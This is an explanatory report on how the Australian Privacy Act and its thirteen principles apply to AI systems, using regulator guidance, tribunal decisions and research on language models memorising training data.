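# The Australian Privacy Principles and AI systems that process personal information

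## What the Australian Privacy Principles are and whom they bind

The Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) are thirteen rules on how Australian government agencies and most larger private organisations handle information about people. They form a schedule to the Privacy Act 1988 (Cth), the main federal privacy statute. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which includes the Privacy Commissioner, enforces the Act. On 12 March 2014, the APPs replaced two older sets of rules, the Information Privacy Principles and the National Privacy Principles (OAIC, *The Australian Privacy Principles*, 2014). Anyone who must comply with the APPs is an "APP entity".

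The principles apply to personal information, which means information or an opinion, whether true or not, about an identified or reasonably identifiable individual. Some principles are stricter for sensitive information, a listed subset that includes health and biometric information.

The order of the thirteen principles roughly follows the life of a record, from planning and collection through use and storage to the individual's right to see and correct it. The table below summarises them using the titles and purposes in the OAIC's *APP quick reference tool*. The last column marks the nine that matter most for AI.

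| APP | Subject | Rule in brief | Key for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Open and transparent management | Handle personal information openly and keep a clear, current privacy policy | Yes |
| 2 | Anonymity and pseudonymity | Let people withhold their name or use a pseudonym, with limited exceptions | |
| 3 | Collection of solicited information | Collect only what the entity reasonably needs, by lawful and fair means; sensitive information usually needs consent | Yes |
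| 4 | Unsolicited information | Check whether the entity could lawfully have collected what it never asked for; if not, generally destroy or de-identify it | |
| 5 | Notification of collection | Tell people that the entity is collecting their information, and why | Yes |
| 6 | Use or disclosure | Keep to the purpose of collection unless the person consents or another exception applies | Yes |
| 7 | Direct marketing | Use personal information for direct marketing only on set conditions | |
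| 8 | Cross-border disclosure | Before disclosing information overseas, take reasonable steps to see that the recipient respects the APPs | Yes |
| 9 | Government related identifiers | Do not adopt identifiers such as Medicare numbers as the organisation's own, with exceptions | |
| 10 | Quality | Take reasonable steps to keep information accurate, up to date and complete | Yes |
| 11 | Security | Take reasonable steps to protect information, and to destroy or de-identify it once no longer needed | Yes |
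| 12 | Access | Give people their own information on request, unless an exception applies | Yes |
| 13 | Correction | Take reasonable steps to correct wrong information | Yes |

Several of the principles require entities to take "reasonable steps". This is an objective standard that depends on the circumstances, so a hospital may have to do much more than a florist with a mailing list to comply with the same principle. Under APP 11, as summarised in the OAIC's *APP Quick reference tool*, entities must take reasonable steps to protect personal information from misuse, interference and loss, and from unauthorised access, modification or disclosure.

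### Who is an APP entity

Federal agencies of any size are APP entities, and so are private bodies that meet the definition of "organisation". The OAIC's *Rights and responsibilities* defines an organisation as a sole trader, company, partnership, unincorporated association or trust that is not a small business operator, a registered political party or a state or territory authority. For this purpose, a small business has an annual turnover of A$3 million or less.

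That threshold leaves many firms outside the Act, including young AI companies, but some small businesses are still covered. A private business that provides a health service and holds health information falls under the Act at any turnover, even if health care is a sideline. The OAIC's *What is a health service provider* gives general practitioners, dentists, pharmacists, radiology services and IVF clinics as examples, so a two-doctor practice that buys an AI note-taking tool must meet the same principles as a private hospital. The Act also covers small businesses that trade in personal information or provide services under a contract with the federal government. Other small businesses can choose to be treated as organisations under the Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2022).

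Because of the small business exemption, a software firm with a turnover of A$2 million may have no duties under the Act for files that its customer, such as a bank or an insurer, must protect. The customer's own duties stay the same, and it cannot rely on the regulator to oversee its supplier.

The employee records exemption applies to a type of conduct, unlike the small business exemption, which applies to a type of organisation. A private employer need not follow the APPs when it handles a record it holds about a current or former employee, if the handling relates directly to the employment. DataGuidance, a legal information service, describes the exemption as applying to records "once held by the employer", so the Act still covers the initial collection. The exemption does not cover a company's use of a model to rank applications from unsuccessful job applicants, because they never become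 employees. It might cover the company's use of the same model to summarise staff performance reviews, but it does not cover an outside AI provider that processes those reviews, since the provider is not the employer. Federal agencies cannot use the exemption at all.

DataGuidance also lists exemptions for political acts and practices and for purely personal or domestic handling of information. Someone who pastes a relative's medical letter into a chatbot at home is outside the Act. If a clinic's receptionist pastes a medical letter into one as part of the job, the Act treats that as the clinic's conduct.

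The OAIC's *What privacy laws apply in each state and territory* explains that the federal Act does not cover state, territory or local government agencies, apart from the Norfolk Island administration and some state authorities. Most states and territories have their own equivalent legislation. A public hospital and a private hospital in the same city can therefore run the same AI product under different privacy statutes.

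### The "Australian link" and foreign AI companies

Many of the best-known generative AI services come from companies based outside Australia. The Act applies to an organisation's conduct abroad if the organisation has an "Australian link" under section 5B. A company has this link if it is incorporated in Australia or carries on business there.

Until December 2022, the Act applied to a foreign company only if it had also collected or held the information in Australia. Parliament removed that condition, which matters for AI because a developer can gather its training data and run its models entirely on machines elsewhere. The remaining test is whether the company "carries on business" in Australia, a phrase the Act does not define. Courts decide this on the facts, and a company can meet the test without an Australian office. A foreign provider that sells subscriptions to Australian businesses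 would struggle to argue that it is outside the Act. It is much less clear whether the Act covers a developer that puts a model online for anyone to download but has no customers or revenue in Australia.

### A technology-neutral law and the force of guidance

None of the thirteen principles is about AI, but the OAIC's *Australian Privacy Principles* describes them as principles-based and technology neutral. The OAIC's guidance therefore states that the Act applies to every use of AI that involves personal information, including training and testing a system. The newest addition to the principles doesn't mention AI either. From 10 December 2026, it requires privacy policies to disclose certain automated decisions, and the duty depends on whether a "computer program" is used. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this term can include a spreadsheet with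 automated formulas.

Wording this general does not go out of date when the technology changes, but it leaves companies uncertain about what they must do. The Act does not specify what reasonable steps are for a chatbot, so a company has to look to the regulator.

In October 2024 the OAIC published two guides on AI. The first is for businesses that use AI products, including free public chatbots, and the second is for developers that use personal information to train generative models. Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind said in the OAIC's launch statement that the guides "should remove any doubt" about how existing law applies to AI. That is too strong, because a court could interpret the law differently from the regulator. In the same statement Kind called for a new duty on businesses to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, which suggests that the regulator already thought existing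 law fell short.

The two guides remain the OAIC's position on AI. However, the OAIC published them weeks before Parliament passed the 2024 reforms, and on automated decisions readers also need its *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, which came out on 30 September 2026.

The OAIC's guidance is not legally binding. The OAIC issues it under section 28 of the Act, which lets the Commissioner make guidelines for avoiding interferences with privacy and promote understanding of the principles, according to the OAIC's *Australian Privacy Principles guidelines*. A company that departs from a guideline has broken the law only if it has also breached the Act. The deployer guide contains both legal requirements and advice. It restates APP 6 when it says that a business may use personal information only for the purpose it was collected for, unless an exception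 applies. It also advises businesses to keep personal information out of publicly available generative AI tools, which the OAIC calls "a matter of best practice". Ignoring that advice is not in itself a breach, but it is risky because the OAIC decides whom to investigate, and a company that disregarded published warnings will find it harder to show that its steps were reasonable.

A determination, which is a formal finding the Privacy Commissioner makes after an investigation, carries more force. It can declare that an entity has breached the Act, direct it to change a practice and award compensation. The entity must comply, but if it refuses, the OAIC has to ask a federal court for an order, and the court decides afresh whether the breach occurred.

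An entity that disputes a determination can apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reconsiders the case on its merits and may substitute its own decision. Later decision-makers usually take the Tribunal's reasoning seriously, but it isn't binding precedent. A party can appeal the Tribunal's decision to the Federal Court on a question of law. This is the first level at which an interpretation of the Act binds the OAIC and the Tribunal in later cases. OAIC guides are best read as a good indication of what the regulator would argue.

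### The 2024 Act and the 2026 draft Bill

The government is revising the law in stages, in response to 116 proposals from a review that the Attorney-General's Department published in February 2023.

The first stage was the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 (the 2024 Act), which passed both Houses on 29 November 2024. It gave the OAIC stronger enforcement powers, created a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, and added provisions on children's online privacy, data breaches and automated decisions (DataGuidance, *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024 introduced to House of Representatives*, 2024). Some of it is only now taking effect. The OAIC (2026) announced on 3 December that it had used its new powers to issue infringement and compliance notices for the first time.

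The second stage is so far only a proposal. On 31 August 2026 the government released an exposure draft (a draft for public comment) of the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026 (the 2026 draft Bill). According to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Privacy Reform*, the 2026 draft Bill would rewrite core definitions such as personal information and disclosure, and replace APPs 3, 4 and 6 with a single test of whether handling is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. Rountree, Guyot and colleagues (2026) judge in *A new era for privacy* that it would be the most significant overhaul since the APPs began in 2014.

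*Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), an announcement from the Attorney-General's portfolio, named AI among the risks that prompted the draft. The draft still follows the earlier drafting approach and contains no set of AI rules. Crompton and Shao (2026) call it "technology-agnostic".

Submissions closed on 18 September 2026, and the Attorney-General's Department says the Bill is subject to further government consideration. *Australia's Privacy Act reforms*, by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, noted during the consultation that the Bill had not gone to Parliament and might change or not proceed. By early December 2026 there was still no report that it had been introduced. The Bill does not bind anyone, and the thirteen principles in the table remain the law.

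### AI terms and a working case

Privacy duties apply to particular things people do with data, so it helps to be exact about how an AI product works. The OAIC's deployer guide distinguishes a model, such as GPT-4, from a system, such as the ChatGPT app. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to calculate an output from an input. A system is a usable product built around one or more models. A large language model generates human-like text. A generative AI service is a product built on a model that produces text, images or other content, and people usually access it over the internet.

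A developer trains a model by running it over a great deal of data and repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters until its outputs improve. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller, round of training on material chosen to suit the model to a particular task, and it also changes the parameters.

A prompt is the input a model receives when it is used, which may be a question, a set of instructions or a whole document. In retrieval, software searches an organisation's documents and automatically adds the relevant ones to the prompt so that the model can answer from them. Neither prompting nor retrieval changes the model's parameters, but the service provider may keep a copy of what it received and could later train on it.

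A developer builds, trains or fine-tunes a model, and a deployer uses an AI system to provide a product or service or for internal work. A company can be both.

For example, an Australian insurer with 400,000 customers might use a language model to summarise claims files and save its staff reading time. The files contain health information, such as medical reports and treatment histories, and an outside provider hosts the model overseas. When a claims handler asks for a summary, the insurer's software retrieves the documents in the file, adds an instruction and sends the whole prompt to the provider's servers, which return the summary. Even at A$100 a year from each customer, the insurer would turn over A$40 million, so it is an APP entity. It is a deployer rather than a developer because it has not trained or fine-tuned the model.

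## When data in an AI system counts as personal information

The APPs restrict only what an organisation does with personal information. Whether they apply to a prompt, a summary or a model depends on how section 6 of the Act defines "personal information", especially the words "about" and "reasonably identifiable". Information can meet the definition whether or not it is recorded in a material form.

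### Information "about" an individual

The main authority on the word "about" is the Federal Court of Australia's *Privacy Commissioner v Telstra Corporation Limited* (2017). In June 2013 the journalist Ben Grubb asked Telstra, a telephone company, for all the metadata it held on his mobile service. Telstra provided his bills and call records but withheld network data, such as the internet addresses allocated to his phone. The Privacy Commissioner ordered Telstra to release most of it. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal (since replaced by the Administrative Review Tribunal) set that order aside. Its Deputy President reasoned that the data was about how Telstra delivered a service, and compared it to a mechanic's record of work on a customer's car.

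The Commissioner appealed, arguing that information is always about a person if an organisation can work out their identity from it. Three judges rejected this, holding that the individual must be a subject matter of the information, which is a separate question from whether anyone can identify them. But they added that information can have several subject matters, and that an item not about a person by itself may be about them in combination with other items.

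The ruling is narrow. It concerned the wording in force before March 2014. The Court also never decided whether the network data was about Grubb, because the Commissioner had not challenged the Tribunal's finding on that data. In *When is information about an individual*, Norton Rose Fulbright thought the reasoning would apply equally to the current definition but saw no substantive shift in the law.

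The regulator reads "about" broadly. The OAIC's *What is personal information* (2017) says information is also about someone if it reveals or conveys something about them. In one of its examples, an insurer's investigator writes a report on a broken-down car that never names the owner but concludes that the owner drove negligently, so parts of the report may be about the owner as well as the car. Claims files contain many such documents. A server log showing that a model took two seconds to respond is closer to Telstra's network data.

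### Who can identify the individual

Information can identify a person without naming them if it distinguishes them from everyone else in a group. An individual is reasonably identifiable if someone could identify them by combining the information with other available information. According to the OAIC's *Chapter B Key concepts*, whether this is possible in practice depends on who has access to the information, what else they have, and the time and cost involved. Information is generally not personal if identifying someone from it is so impractical that there is almost no likelihood of it happening.

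The same data can therefore be personal information for one holder and not for another. The OAIC gives the example of a company that replaces the names in its customer files with codes and sends the files to an analytics firm. The files may not be personal information for the firm, but they still are for the company if its staff can match the codes to customers. An insurer that strips names from its prompts is in the same position as the company because it still has the original claims files.

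Removing names may not be enough for the recipient either. In 2000, a university student found the Governor of Massachusetts in a health insurance dataset that contained no names. Voter rolls showed that six people in Cambridge shared the Governor's date of birth. Three were men, and only one of them lived in his postcode. A claims summary that gives a suburb, an accident date and an unusual injury could identify a claimant in a similar way. Technology vendors that rely on an industry notion of personally identifying information can fail the legal test, according to *The unexpected reach of privacy law*, an LSJ article for lawyers.

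### Hard examples

Suppose the insurer's model writes in a summary that a named claimant has a conviction for fraud, when she has none. This false statement is still personal information about her. The OAIC's developer guide expressly covers hallucinations, the false statements that a model generates. The statement is probably sensitive information too, because a person's criminal record is on the statutory list. If the model had instead invented a witness called John Smith and given no other details, nobody would be reasonably identifiable.

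The same guide covers deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images, video or audio of real people. A deepfake is personal information if viewers can recognise the person. It is also sensitive information if it clearly implies one of the listed matters, such as a disability. Under the OAIC's approach, a surname associated with one ethnic group is not sensitive information by itself, because the implication is too weak. A synthetic face that resembles no real person is not personal information.

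An AI system can create sensitive information by inferring a health condition from ordinary information. If a home insurance claim mentions a damaged stair lift, for example, the model might add that the customer probably has a mobility impairment. That note is sensitive because an opinion about someone's health is health information even if it is wrong. It is less clear whether the original claim is sensitive, since the stair lift could be for anyone in the household.

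An embedding is a list of numbers that software calculates from a passage of text so that it can find other passages with a similar meaning. Many retrieval systems store one for each passage in a claims file. The numbers mean nothing to a human reader, but the insurer's system must link each embedding to its source document so that a search can return results. The embedding therefore resembles a client number, which the OAIC treats as personal information where an agency can connect it to a client. An outside provider that stores the embeddings without these links has a better argument that they are not personal information, unless it can reconstruct the text. The OAIC's developer guide does not discuss embeddings, so this is reasoning by analogy.

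Whether a chat log under a pseudonym is personal information depends on what the user typed and who has the log. In 2006 AOL released the search records of 658,000 users without their names. New York Times journalists identified "Subscriber 4417749", a 62-year-old woman, from her searches about local estate agents, her dog and her numb fingers. Chatbot conversations can be at least as revealing. If the provider also has an email address or payment details for the account, the log is almost certainly personal information when held by the provider.

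### How a model memorises a record

It is harder to say whether a trained model itself contains personal information. Training changes the model's parameters, often called weights, rather than storing copies of records in the model, but the parameters can retain traces of a record.

Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Early on, most of the improvement comes from patterns that many records share, such as the layout of a discharge letter or the symptoms that accompany a disease. The remaining errors involve details that no general pattern could predict, such as one patient's name. Further training can reduce those errors only by fitting the parameters to individual records. The model may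 then assign a high probability to the right name when given the words that precede that name in the file.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, studied when models memorise private details. They split each dataset in half, trained one model on each half, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the same details. Only one of the models had trained on any given detail, so a higher probability from that model was evidence of memorisation. The datasets were student essays, synthetic job applications and clinical cases. Memorisation kept growing after the model had reached its best performance on unseen records, and levelled off only after about ten times as much training. Stopping training at the point of best performance prevented much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare details that are hard to predict. Memorisation was worse with smaller datasets.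 An insurer that fine-tuned a model on a few thousand claims files would have both a small dataset and rare details of this kind.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, measured how often a model reproduced text from real patient records. They fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System with the identifying details left in. They then gave the model passages from those records and looked for runs of 30 tokens in its output that matched the originals exactly. The match rate was 2.3% with 50-token passages and 28.2% with 500-token passages, up from 0% and 7.2% before fine-tuning.

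The researchers confirmed 3,192 items of protected health information, the American term for identifying details in health records, across 10,000 outputs. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. The total overstates the danger somewhat, because a date or age on its own rarely identifies anyone, and the test relied on passages from the real records, which an outsider would not usually have. But a manual check of 200 outputs also found 98 sensitive details of other kinds, including histories of substance use.

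Exact recall was much rarer in a study of German hospital records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, a task for which the names were irrelevant. They gave each model the text that came just before a person's name and took its most likely continuation. The models produced the correct name between 1 and 40 times each, and only two of the seven did better than before fine-tuning, so many of the correct answers were probably guesses. But some models became much more likely to produce names from elsewhere in the dataset, and one model's count rose from 945 to 4,803.

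The risk also varies between people. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues, which tested whether an attacker could tell that a model had been trained on a particular patient's data. On average the attack did barely better than chance, but it worked almost perfectly for some patients, who were disproportionately from under-represented groups. A low average leak rate is therefore weak evidence that a model contains no one's personal information.

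### Whether anyone "holds" the information in a model

Several APPs, including the security principle, apply to personal information that an entity "holds", meaning that the entity possesses or controls a record containing the information. The Act defines "record" to include a document or an electronic or other device.

There is a good case for treating a file of weights as a record. A developer has the file on its servers and can run the model at any time. The weights are unreadable as numbers, but this should not matter, because the OAIC considers that an entity holds information even if it needs decryption software to access it. The OAIC also accepts that personal information can be latent in a physical item, such as DNA in human tissue. And if a model can reproduce a passage from a patient's file when the prompt does not contain it, the passage must in some sense be in the weights. If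 the weights were not a record, a company could train a model on its files, delete the files, and have no duty to protect what the model can still reproduce.

The case against treating model weights as personal information starts with *Telstra*. Weights describe statistical patterns across a huge body of text, and a developer could argue that no individual is their subject matter. The judges' acceptance that information can have several subjects weakens this argument. A better objection is that identification may be impractical. Nobody can read through the weights to see whose details are there, and someone who needs most of a record to extract the rest learns little. The Munich results support a further objection, that a correct name in an output may be a lucky guess. Treating the whole file as a record about everyone in the training data also creates a problem of scale, because each of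 them could ask for access to it and for corrections, and developers cannot yet reliably remove one person's data from a model.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) has not settled whether an AI model itself contains personal information. In its developer guide, it warns that attackers may make a model regurgitate its training data, and it tells developers to consider how to secure "training datasets and AI models" under APP 11. It also expects a developer's privacy policy to explain how access and correction will work for the model. This suggests that the OAIC thinks models can contain personal information. But it never calls a model a record or states that a developer holds the information in one, and it places APPs 11, 12 and 13 outside the guide's scope. Its general advice is to assume that the Privacy Act applies if there is any doubt. European regulators decide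 the question model by model, while under California's statute AI systems can contain personal information.

On the present wording, the answer probably depends on the model too. If a developer could extract a real person's details from a model with reasonable effort, its weights probably contain personal information. This is probably true of the Yale model, but it might not be true of a model whose developer had removed the identifying details and then tested it thoroughly for leaks. In the working case, the provider has the weights and the insurer does not, so the question would matter to the insurer only if it fine-tuned a copy of its own. The insurer would then be wise to protect that copy as carefully as the claims files.

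### De-identified training data and the I-MED case

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by de-identifying the data before training. This usually means removing direct identifiers, such as names and addresses, and then removing or altering anything else that could identify someone, such as a rare disease. De-identified information is not personal information, so the APPs do not apply to it.

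The OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published on 31 July 2025, provides the leading Australian example. I-MED is Australia's largest medical imaging network. Between April 2020 and January 2022, it supplied Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai, with fewer than 30 million patient studies (complete imaging sessions) and a similar number of written reports. Annalise.ai used the data to train a diagnostic model. I-MED did not notify the patients or ask for their consent. The OAIC began its inquiries after media reports in September 2024.

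I-MED had separated the data from its main dataset and scanned it with text recognition software. It replaced names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers with hashes, strings of characters calculated from the original values. It shifted dates by a random amount, merged unusual values into broad groups, and redacted text in and near the edges of the scans. The contract prohibited Annalise.ai from making patients identifiable or passing the data on, and required it to store the data securely and report any personal information it received by mistake. These terms mattered because hashing is weak protection for values such as phone numbers. Anyone who knows the method can hash every possible number and look for a match, unless the method includes a secret value.

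Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind concluded that the data was no longer personal information because the de-identification steps, supported by sound governance, had made the risk of re-identification low enough, though not zero. OAIC staff found nothing identifiable in the samples they reviewed. De-identification had failed in a very small number of instances. Annalise.ai noticed and reported these, and the companies then deleted or de-identified the material. Kind closed the inquiries without further action.

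Other companies have reason to be careful about relying on this outcome, because it came from preliminary inquiries, not a full investigation, and the OAIC stated that it was not endorsing I-MED's practices. In its developer guide, the OAIC treats de-identification as a use of personal information for a secondary purpose, which needs a basis under APP 6, but the I-MED report does not discuss what that basis was. Free text is also hard to de-identify. In the Yale study, the manual check of 200 outputs found 30 identifying details that a leading detection tool had missed. Otorepec, a director at the OAIC, wrote in October 2024 that de-identified information is increasingly open to re-identification.

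Critics were more concerned about patients' lack of choice. The University of Wollongong's *An imaging company gave its patients' X-rays and CT scans*, written before the OAIC reached its conclusion, said that I-MED's privacy policy mentioned sharing data with research bodies, but that only 20% of Australians read and understand such policies. Some patients were reportedly avoiding the company. InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* reported that the then Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, and the Greens had also raised concerns. The OAIC's conclusion does not address this criticism, because the APPs give patients no say in who trains on their data once it is de-identified, however sensitive the original scans were.

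### What the 2026 draft Bill would change

The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* would replace "about" with "relates to". In its consultation paper, the department explains that information may relate to a person because of how an organisation uses it. A building inspector's findings on storm damage relate to the property, but they also relate to the inspector if a regulator later uses them to investigate the inspector for negligence. The change would weaken arguments based on *Telstra* and make it easier to classify an embedding as personal information, at least where the insurer uses it to help decide a claim.

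The new definition would affect the pseudonymous chat log most. A note to the definition states that a person can be identifiable even if their name is unknown, as long as the information allows others to single them out or deal with them as a distinct individual. It lists pseudonyms and patterns of activity as examples. A provider that recognises a returning user and tailors its responses to them could no longer treat the log as non-personal just because the user's identity is unknown.

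The draft mainly clarifies when an insurer that infers a health condition collects sensitive information. If a claim mentions a stair lift, the insurer would collect sensitive information when it recorded the inference or first used the claim as health information, whichever came first, and not merely by receiving the claim. If it had collected the claim for that purpose, it would collect sensitive information at the outset. The draft also adds precise location tracking to the list of sensitive information, which could affect car insurers that monitor driving. The hallucinated conviction and the deepfake are already covered and would remain so.

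Under the draft, information would count as de-identified only "at a particular time, or in particular circumstances". Once in effect, the new definition would apply to everything an entity held, including data acquired earlier. A company that de-identified a training set in 2020 would have to consider whether newer techniques or newly available data had made people identifiable again. The draft's core definitions do not mention model weights or change the meaning of "holds", so a court would still have to decide whether a model is a record.

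## Collecting and generating personal information with AI

APP 3 governs when and how an organisation may collect personal information. In May 2026 the regulator reissued its guidelines on the principle, with new examples about AI, web scraping and facial recognition. The revised chapter, the OAIC's *Australian Privacy Principle 3* (2026), draws on several recent decisions. Two of them are still under review, so parts of the chapter may change.

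### What counts as collection

An organisation collects personal information when it obtains the information, from any source and by any method, for inclusion in a record or a generally available publication. The OAIC therefore treats scraping public websites as collection. It also treats creating or inferring personal information from material the organisation already holds as collection.

On that view, when the insurer saves its model's summary of a claims file, it has probably collected personal information again, even though every fact came from its own records. A plain summary will rarely be a problem, because the insurer needs it to handle the claim. Saving an inference is riskier. If the insurer records the model's inference about the health of the customer with the damaged stair lift, it collects health information and needs either her consent or an exception.

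An organisation collects personal information even if it holds the information for only a few milliseconds. This point comes from litigation over Bunnings, a hardware chain that used facial recognition in more than 60 stores between November 2018 and November 2021. The system probably captured hundreds of thousands of people, according to the OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*. Software converted each face on the security cameras into a vector (a set of numbers) and compared it with the vectors of a few hundred people whom Bunnings had linked to violence, theft or other misconduct. If the software found no match, it deleted the data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

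Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026), in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*, report that Bunnings argued it had merely created the vectors. On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal ruled that Bunnings had collected data about everyone, including shoppers who matched nobody, and that there is "no minimum temporal threshold for collection". Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology* notes that Bunnings had conceded the point about time, so the Tribunal did not have to settle it. Even so, the regulator and the Tribunal now agree on it, so a vendor's promise that its model discards its input immediately will not take that input outside APP 3.

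### Necessary and proportionate

An organisation may collect personal information only if the information is reasonably necessary for one of its functions or activities. It must first identify the function or activity. The OAIC looks at what the organisation actually does, so an organisation cannot make AI development one of its functions just by saying so on its website. A planned activity counts if the organisation has decided to carry it out and has established plans. The organisation must then show that a properly informed, reasonable person would agree that the collection is necessary. Information that is merely helpful or convenient fails this test, and information gathered in case it becomes useful later usually fails too.

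Kind (2026), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into IRE Pty Ltd (Privacy)*, applied the test to 2Apply, IRE's online platform, which had processed more than 8.5 million rental applications. IRE gave estate agents a default list of questions for applicants. Kind found that an agent needs to know who an applicant is, whether they can pay the rent and whether they are likely to look after the property. IRE therefore had no need to ask about gender, bankruptcy, visa expiry or the names and ages of dependants. It could justify asking for emergency contacts and vehicle details, but only from the successful applicant.

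IRE also argued that it needed the data to improve its service. Kind called this circular, because agents could ask for more questions and IRE could then cite their requests as the reason for collecting the answers. She added that IRE could improve the form with technical metrics and usability tests, without identifying anyone. An AI company that collects conversations "to improve our models" is open to the same objection, although it has a better answer if it can show that de-identified conversations would not be enough.

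Kind ordered IRE to stop collecting ten types of information within 60 days and to pay for an independent review of its practices. The Tribunal is reviewing the determination, and no outcome had been reported by early December 2026.

Mallesons' *Dark patterns in focus* (2026) calls the decision a "notably strict" reading of the law. Kind accepted that "necessary" does not mean indispensable, but she then asked whether the platform could do without each item, which comes close to requiring that each be indispensable. Gilbert + Tobin's *Data minimisation and dark patterns* contrasts her approach with the *Bunnings* ruling, in which the Tribunal took a looser view of necessity. IRE's review may show which reading prevails.

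The OAIC also expects collection to be proportionate. An organisation should weigh the effect on people's privacy against the benefits, and collect the minimum it needs. APP 3 does not mention proportionality, but Kind found a duty to minimise data implicit in the words "reasonably necessary". The OAIC acknowledges that this is unsettled while the IRE review continues. Its AI example is a company that collects personal information to train a model when de-identified data, or less data, would have been enough. Deployers face a similar temptation to collect too much, because processing a long file with a model takes little effort. An insurer using AI to assess a claim for a broken wrist still does not need the claimant's full medical history.

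### Lawful and fair means

A collection is unlawful if it involves a crime such as hacking, a civil wrong such as trespass, or a breach of a court order. According to the OAIC, a breach of contract does not make a collection unlawful. A developer that ignores a website's terms of use may therefore still collect information lawfully, though the terms could affect whether the collection was fair.

Fairness is much harder to define. Collecting information through intimidation, deception or unreasonable intrusion is unfair, but the Tribunal agreed with the Commissioner in *Court Data Australia* (2025) that this is not a complete definition and that context matters. Covert collection is usually unfair, except in cases such as fraud investigations. The OAIC also considers what people would reasonably expect, whether they are vulnerable and how much harm could follow. Telling people about a collection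 does not by itself make it fair.

In the IRE case, Kind considered for the first time how the design of an online form affects fairness. The 2Apply form told applicants that extra details would "help speed up your application process" and that leaving them out might affect whether an agent considered them suitable. Applicants also had to accept direct marketing to apply. Kind accepted that the statements about applications were not necessarily untrue, but she thought the statements pressured people into giving more information than they otherwise would in a housing shortage where the agent chooses the platform. She found the collection unfair on these and other grounds, including the amount of data and the security risks of holding it.

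### Directly from the individual

An organisation must collect information about a person from that person unless this is unreasonable or impracticable. Inconvenience, time and cost don't justify an exception unless the burden is excessive. According to the OAIC, the inconvenience of asking customers for their details does not justify buying them from a data broker to fill gaps in customer records. An insurer has a stronger case for getting a medical report from the treating doctor, because claimants generally expect it and the doctor's account is more reliable.

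The OAIC does not explain how this rule applies to an inference, which comes from a model rather than a person. On one cautious reading, an insurer that wants to know whether a customer has a mobility impairment should ask her.

### Consent and the facial recognition cases

An organisation can usually collect sensitive information only if the collection is necessary and the person consents. For consent to be valid, the person must be adequately informed, agree voluntarily, and have the capacity to understand and communicate the decision. The consent must also be current and specific. It can be implied, but the OAIC advises organisations to seek express consent for sensitive information and not to infer consent merely because someone received a notice or failed to object. An old policy document that lets the insurer "process information using technology" would be too vague to cover a model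 that infers health conditions.

Five exceptions cover collection that a law requires or authorises, certain health situations, enforcement bodies, non-profit organisations and a list of "permitted general situations". One of these situations is collection that is reasonably necessary for a legal claim. The OAIC gives the example of an insurer that collects health information about a claimant it suspects of misrepresenting an injury. That would not cover running a model over every claimant's file to look for undisclosed conditions.

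*Bunnings* turned on two other permitted general situations, serious threats to safety and suspected unlawful activity. For both, the organisation must reasonably believe that the collection is necessary. Kind decided in 2024 that Bunnings did not qualify and should have obtained consent. The Tribunal disagreed with her in three respects:

- **The question to ask.** Kind had considered whether the collection was in fact necessary. The Tribunal considered whether Bunnings reasonably believed that it was.
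- **The meaning of "necessary".** Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology* reports that the Commissioner argued for "essential". The Tribunal required something more than helpful but less than indispensable.
- **The result.** Both looked at whether the system suited the problem, whether less intrusive alternatives existed and whether the intrusion was proportionate. The Tribunal found for Bunnings on all three.

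The Tribunal relied heavily on the facts. Repeat offenders were responsible for serious violence and theft, the stores were large, and they sold axes and screwdrivers that people could use as weapons. Bunnings also deleted unmatched data quickly and had staff check each match. Kind did not appeal, but she warned retailers in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* not to treat the ruling as "a green light".

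In August 2025 Kind also made a determination against Kmart, a department store chain that had used facial recognition to detect refund fraud. Kmart relied on the exception for suspected unlawful activity, which allows collection that is necessary to take "appropriate action". Kind defined the action as detecting and preventing fraudulent returns. She did not accept that it included Kmart's chosen method, such as having a database of faces available. Otherwise a company could define the action as running its system and then easily show that the system was necessary. The Tribunal will hear Kmart's case in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. Kmart may find it harder to show proportionality than Bunnings did, since refund fraud is less serious than violence against staff.

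### The APP 5 notice

An organisation that collects personal information must also take reasonable steps to notify the person before or at the time of collection, or as soon as practicable afterwards. The notice covers matters such as the circumstances and purposes of the collection. A privacy policy on a website is generally not enough to meet this requirement.

Bunnings lost on this point before both the Commissioner and the Tribunal. Its first signs mentioned only video surveillance. Later signs said that surveillance "may include facial recognition", but the Tribunal thought this still failed to explain how the system worked, what it was for and what could happen to a shopper. A notice that a company "may use AI tools" is similarly vague. The insurer would do better to tell claimants that it uses a language model to summarise their files, including medical reports, for its claims staff.

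### Scraping the web to train a model

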